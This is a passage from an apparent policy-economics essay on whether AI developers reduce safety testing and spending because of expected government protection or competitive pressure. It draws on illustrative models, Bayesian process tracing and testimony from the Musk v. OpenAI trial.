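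OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used China as an argument for public money long before the company had a product. From 2017 he repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to Futurism. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work.) He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a New Yorker investigation which found that intelligence agencies had no evidence of such a project, and that one official called the claim a "sales pitch". Whether or not Altman believed the claim, it was an argument for both state support and speed.

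Suppose that news from China convinces a developer that the state would absorb a fifth of an accident loss and that a week's delay would cost a quarter more. In the earlier model, testing falls from 8.0 weeks to 5.8. Each belief accounts for exactly half of the cut, but an outsider who knew only the date of the news and the size of the cut could not work out that split.

Moral hazard and competition would be easier to tell apart after an event that affects only one of them. A court ruling on developers' liability would change what they expect to pay after an accident without making any rival faster. A technical setback at a rival would ease competitive pressure without changing their liability.

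#### Developers that move together

Most political events of 2025 and 2026 reached the leading American developers at about the same time. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them within a month, and six companies signed the White House accord on the same day. Difference-in-differences subtracts any change the companies share. If a political event led every developer to cut testing by three weeks, the method would show no effect.

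An event that protects only one company is easier to study, but that company's rivals may respond. If the protected company cuts testing by two weeks and a rival cuts one week to keep up, comparing the two will show an effect of one week, even though the protection caused three weeks of cuts in total.

The small number of developers matters less when several gain protection together and the rest don't. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies with new or updated safety frameworks in 2025. If four of them gained protection and it had no effect, those four would show the four largest changes only once in 495 times, because there are 495 ways to pick four companies out of 12. Such a result would be convincing evidence if the other eight were similar to those four, but they include developers that trail the frontier or answer to other governments.

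#### Disclosure laws

New laws change what companies publish, even if companies take the same care as before. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, according to CIO Dive. According to TensorFeed's summary, they must also publish an outline of their catastrophic-risk assessment before release and report critical safety incidents to a state office, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

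In the starting case of the testing model, less than two hours of delay costs a developer as much as the $1 million fine, so the fine gives it little reason to test for longer. The fine may still be enough to make a developer publish a document on time. If Google now publishes every model card on the day of release, the law is enough to explain that, and the contrast with its late card in 2025 tells us little about how careful it is.

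OpenAI's two frameworks illustrate the problem. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published for regulators in May 2026, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The voluntary Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A researcher who scored OpenAI's published rules would see them become much stricter about three months after its new agreement with the Pentagon, and might conclude that the government's favour had made the company more careful.

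OpenAI's practice may have changed much less than its text. The new document lists harmful manipulation among its main risks, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is close to its position in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from the voluntary framework.

Companies don't have to write the required text themselves. In November 2025, METR released a safety framework template with example language and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on SB 53 (METR, 2025). METR warned that it did not think the template reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend the template if the rules didn't exist. Two companies that take very different amounts of care could publish nearly the same document by using it.

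Accident counts have a similar weakness. A company that has 40 incidents a year and discloses a quarter of them reports 10. If it then halves its incidents while a new law makes it disclose them all, it reports 20, and its record looks twice as bad.

The EU issued its code in July 2025, the same month that the Pentagon announced its contracts, so a later change in published rules could be a response to either. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying practices that no law requires. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework still includes internal practices that go beyond its legal duties, so a cut to those practices would be more informative than an addition to the legal document.

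### A precaution that costs money but no time

The most useful test is whether a company cuts precautions that cost money but don't delay a release. Cutting them saves no time for a company in a hurry, but a company that expects others to bear its losses has less reason to pay for any precaution.

Suppose a developer spends z million dollars on such a precaution, which guards against a different accident from the one that testing prevents. It wants to make this sum as small as possible:

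c·z + (1−s)·M·q·exp(−m·z)

Here M is the loss from the accident in millions of dollars, q is the probability of the accident without the precaution, and m is the effect of each $1 million spent. The unit cost, c, is 1 if a dollar of spending costs the company exactly a dollar. The developer keeps spending until another $1 million would save only as much as it costs:

z* = (1/m)·ln(m·q·M·(1−s)/c)

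With m = 0.02, each $1 million removes about 2% of the remaining risk. If q = 2%, M = $50 billion and c = 1, the fraction inside the logarithm is 20 and the developer spends about $150 million. If the developer expects the state to absorb half the loss, the fraction drops to 10 and spending falls to about $115 million. The formula does not include the cost of delay, so spending stays at about $150 million however much a week's delay costs.

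The next table puts this beside the testing model, again with illustrative numbers:

| What changes | Weeks of testing | Spending on the second precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | $150 million |
| The developer expects the state to absorb half of any loss | 4.6 | $115 million |
| A week's delay costs twice as much | 4.6 | $150 million |
| A week's delay costs twice as much, and so does each unit of spending | 4.6 | $115 million |
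| The developer thinks both accidents are half as likely as they are | 4.6 | $115 million |

A developer's testing alone cannot show whether it expects protection or loses more from delay, but its testing and its other precaution together can. The contrast could be sharper if both precautions guarded against the same accident, since a developer that had cut its testing because of a rival would then have a reason to spend more on the other precaution to make up for the lost weeks of testing.

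#### When competition strains the budget

The fourth row shows the main objection to the test. Competition can leave a company short of money as well as time. If a developer needs every spare dollar for chips, a dollar spent on safety costs it whatever that dollar would have earned elsewhere. When this doubles c, safety spending falls to $115 million, the same amount as if the developer expected the state to absorb half the loss.

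There is some evidence that tight budgets reduce care. Trout cites studies in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. He also describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company's level of care depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. A company threatened mainly by weak profits cuts precautions to survive, while one threatened mainly by a huge claim for damages may take more care than is efficient. A struggling AI startup is probably in the first group, at least until the industry has had a very expensive accident.

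One way to check for a strained budget is to look at other spending that brings in no customers, such as spending on offices. A company short of money should cut that too, whereas expecting to be protected from accident losses gives it no reason to.

Researchers could also study only companies with plenty of cash, such as Anthropic, but relief from liability should barely affect either spending or testing at companies this valuable. With its whole value of about $1.1 trillion at stake, Anthropic would spend about $307 million on the second precaution, according to the formula. If it expected the state to absorb half of a $50 billion loss, it would spend only about $1 million less.

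Precautions are slightly cheaper for companies close to bankruptcy, because an accident would take any money they hadn't spent. Trout notes that this matters little for rare catastrophes, and the formula gives the same result. With a 2% chance of a ruinous accident, a dollar of care effectively costs about 98 cents, which raises spending by roughly $1 million.

The test also cannot separate a developer that expects protection from one that underestimates the danger, as the last row shows. To tell them apart, researchers would need the developer's private estimates of the risk. If a developer rated an accident as likely and still cut its precautions, it would be hard to attribute the cuts to optimism alone.

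#### Insurance, incident disclosure and staff

Insurance is an obvious candidate for the second precaution. It costs money but takes little time, and insurers may insist on inspections that make an accident less likely. Ordinary policies aren't much use for the test because, according to Trout, business customers practically require developers to have them. Catastrophe cover would be more informative, but he finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer without catastrophe cover may therefore have been unable to buy it.

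State protection can also increase the amount of insurance that companies buy. Trout argues that the American programmes for nuclear power and terrorism did this, because private firms accepted more of the risk in exchange for a predictable government backstop. The most telling observation would therefore be a developer refusing catastrophe cover at a price its rivals accept, where no law requires the purchase.

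Incident disclosure is another candidate, but competition discourages it too. Although telling the public about an accident costs little and need not delay a launch, it can drive customers to a rival. It also gives plaintiffs evidence, as OpenAI's own reports did in California's case. A developer that expected relief from lawsuits might therefore disclose more than others, the opposite of what the simple test would predict. SB 53 also requires some reports, so only disclosures beyond the legal minimum would count.

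Staffing may be a better measure than either, and the alleged cuts to xAI's safeguards team are one example. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve its AGI Readiness Team (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The team studied the risks of very capable AI and how to reduce them.

Haste is a weak explanation for closing a research team like that, because the team costs salaries but need not delay a release. A strained budget is possible, as Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024. But the salaries were surely small beside that loss, and OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs in the company. OpenAI may have decided that the work mattered less than its products, as Campbell's testimony suggests. The closure would also be consistent with OpenAI expecting protection, but we can't tell from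 her account whether it did.

Applying the test properly would require several years of spending figures from several developers. There is no known public record of that kind.

### Process tracing

With so few companies to compare, researchers can study one case closely instead. They can use process tracing, which political scientists use to explain single events. Researchers first list the rival explanations and work out what evidence each would have left behind, such as drafts, emails or minutes. They then ask how much more likely each piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another.

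The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. Suppose a researcher starts with a 30% belief that expected protection made a company noticeably less careful. If a piece of evidence has probability a when that is true and probability b when it is false, the updated belief is:

0.3·a / (0.3·a + 0.7·b)

Suppose the company loosened its safety rules after it won a government contract. The probability of this might be 60% if expected protection mattered and 50% if it didn't, since companies loosen their rules for many reasons. The researcher's belief that expected protection mattered would then rise only from 30% to 34%.

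An internal memo that justified weaker precautions by citing an expected rescue would be stronger evidence of moral hazard. Few executives would write this down, so the probability of such a memo might be only 10% even if expected protection mattered. If it didn't matter, the probability might be 0.5%. The memo is therefore 20 times as likely if expected protection mattered, and finding it would raise the researcher's belief that it did from 30% to about 90%.

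| Evidence | Probability if expected protection mattered | Probability if it didn't | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company loosened its rules after a contract | 0.60 | 0.50 | 34% |
| A memo cites an expected rescue | 0.10 | 0.005 | 90% |
| A complete search finds no such memo | 0.90 | 0.995 | 28% |
| A draft of the looser rules is older than the contract | 0.05 | 0.50 | 4% |

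These probabilities are invented, but they show why the cases of 2025 and 2026 have been so hard to interpret. A researcher would need 17 independent pieces of evidence like the one in the first row to shift their belief as much as one memo would, and pieces from the same industry in the same two years are far from independent.

Political scientists call the memo a "smoking gun" because finding it would almost settle the question, even though its absence would tell us very little. The early draft has nearly the opposite effect, because finding it would almost rule out an explanation that depends on the contract. The employee who led Anthropic's 2026 revision gave this kind of evidence when he said he had been working toward the change for about a year. A dated draft would be stronger evidence because it wouldn't rely on his word.

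The result depends on the probabilities chosen, and people who disagree about a company will probably disagree about those too. Executives might sometimes write about a government rescue just to reassure lenders or impress officials. If such a memo had a 5% probability even at a company whose precautions did not depend on a rescue, finding one would raise the belief only to 46%. OpenAI's public "backstop" remark raised the same difficulty. A private document that weighed the cost of testing against expected government help would be much harder to explain away than one that mentioned the help in passing.

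The researcher also doesn't have to choose one motive. Competition may have made a developer want to cut testing while expected protection made it less afraid to do so. The 30% is the probability that expected protection made a noticeable difference, so strong evidence of competition does not by itself reduce it to zero.

### What court records and insiders have revealed

#### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Internal documents are rare, and the largest public source so far is the lawsuit Elon Musk brought against OpenAI in 2024. He accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's founding nonprofit mission. The trial in Oakland ended on 18 May 2026, when a jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against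 Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so it remains unsettled which witnesses were right.

The records contain many references to rivals and money. In a 2018 email, Musk told his co-founders that competing with Google "needs billions per year immediately or forget it", according to AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said talk of a for-profit company began in 2017, when an OpenAI system beat a professional player at a video game and the founders concluded that further progress would need a big computer. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports.

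Musk's email is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than any published framework, because he wrote it privately and years before the lawsuit. But it explains why OpenAI wanted capital, not why the company later tested a particular model for a week. The Associated Press also concluded that how much profit mattered as a motive remained in dispute.

Other testimony was about safety reviews. According to Futurism, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Campbell said Microsoft had used GPT-4 in India, through Bing, before OpenAI's safety board evaluated the model, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), a newsletter summary. Musk's lawyer also contended that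 Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. An expert on nonprofits, assuming the lawyer's account was true, testified that a board should not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

A company might skip a review because it is in a hurry or because it isn't afraid of the consequences, so these accounts barely help us tell the two explanations apart. They are more useful for dating the problem. The episodes, like GPT-4o's week of tests, took place before 2025, so the second Trump administration's policies can't have caused them.

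Almost everyone involved had something to gain. Musk owned a competitor that stood to benefit if the suit held OpenAI back, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes. OpenAI's lawyer implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The nonprofit expert charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour. Murati had founded a rival AI company, but she said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. That makes her a more credible critic than someone who had tried to remove him.

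No known public report describes trial evidence that OpenAI took less care because it expected the state to help. The lack of such a report means little, because even a complete search that found no memo would lower the estimate in the earlier example only from 30% to 28%, and this search was far from complete. The lawyers were arguing about a charity's mission, so they had little reason to ask what executives expected from the government after an accident.

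#### Insiders' accounts

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed playing world powers against one another in the company's early years, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, described the plan as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. OpenAI says nobody took such a plan seriously and staff had only discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage countries to cooperate. Futurism reports that the company dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit.

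Together with Altman's claims about China, this suggests that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about government money well before 2025. But they were seeking money to build AI, not protection from the cost of accidents. The officials who dismissed Altman's claims also gave him little reason to expect support to come easily.

Much of the other material concerns Altman's honesty and the company's governance. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos in which Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, listed alleged deceptions. The "OpenAI Files", a 2025 report that Fortune (2025) covered, called for more responsible governance and ethical leadership. If the allegations are true, they give reason to distrust what OpenAI says about its motives, including its denials, but they don't show what those motives were.

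Who speaks out also limits what the public can learn. Insiders so far have come mostly from research, safety teams and the board, and they know when a deadline moved or a review did not happen. Staff in finance, law and government relations, who negotiate with lenders and officials, would know more about any hopes of a rescue.

According to TensorFeed, SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns about whether a developer is following its safety framework. That may bring out more evidence of broken promises, but it may do less for a finance employee who has seen a memo about an expected bailout, because counting on a bailout doesn't obviously breach any framework.

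California's case against OpenAI could produce better evidence, since it concerns the testing of dangerous models and the state can seek a court order for the company's documents. The most useful documents would be advice to the board about liability, reasons for accepting or refusing insurance, and notes of what officials said privately about help after an accident. Dated drafts of safety rules would help show whether those conversations came before the company changed its precautions.
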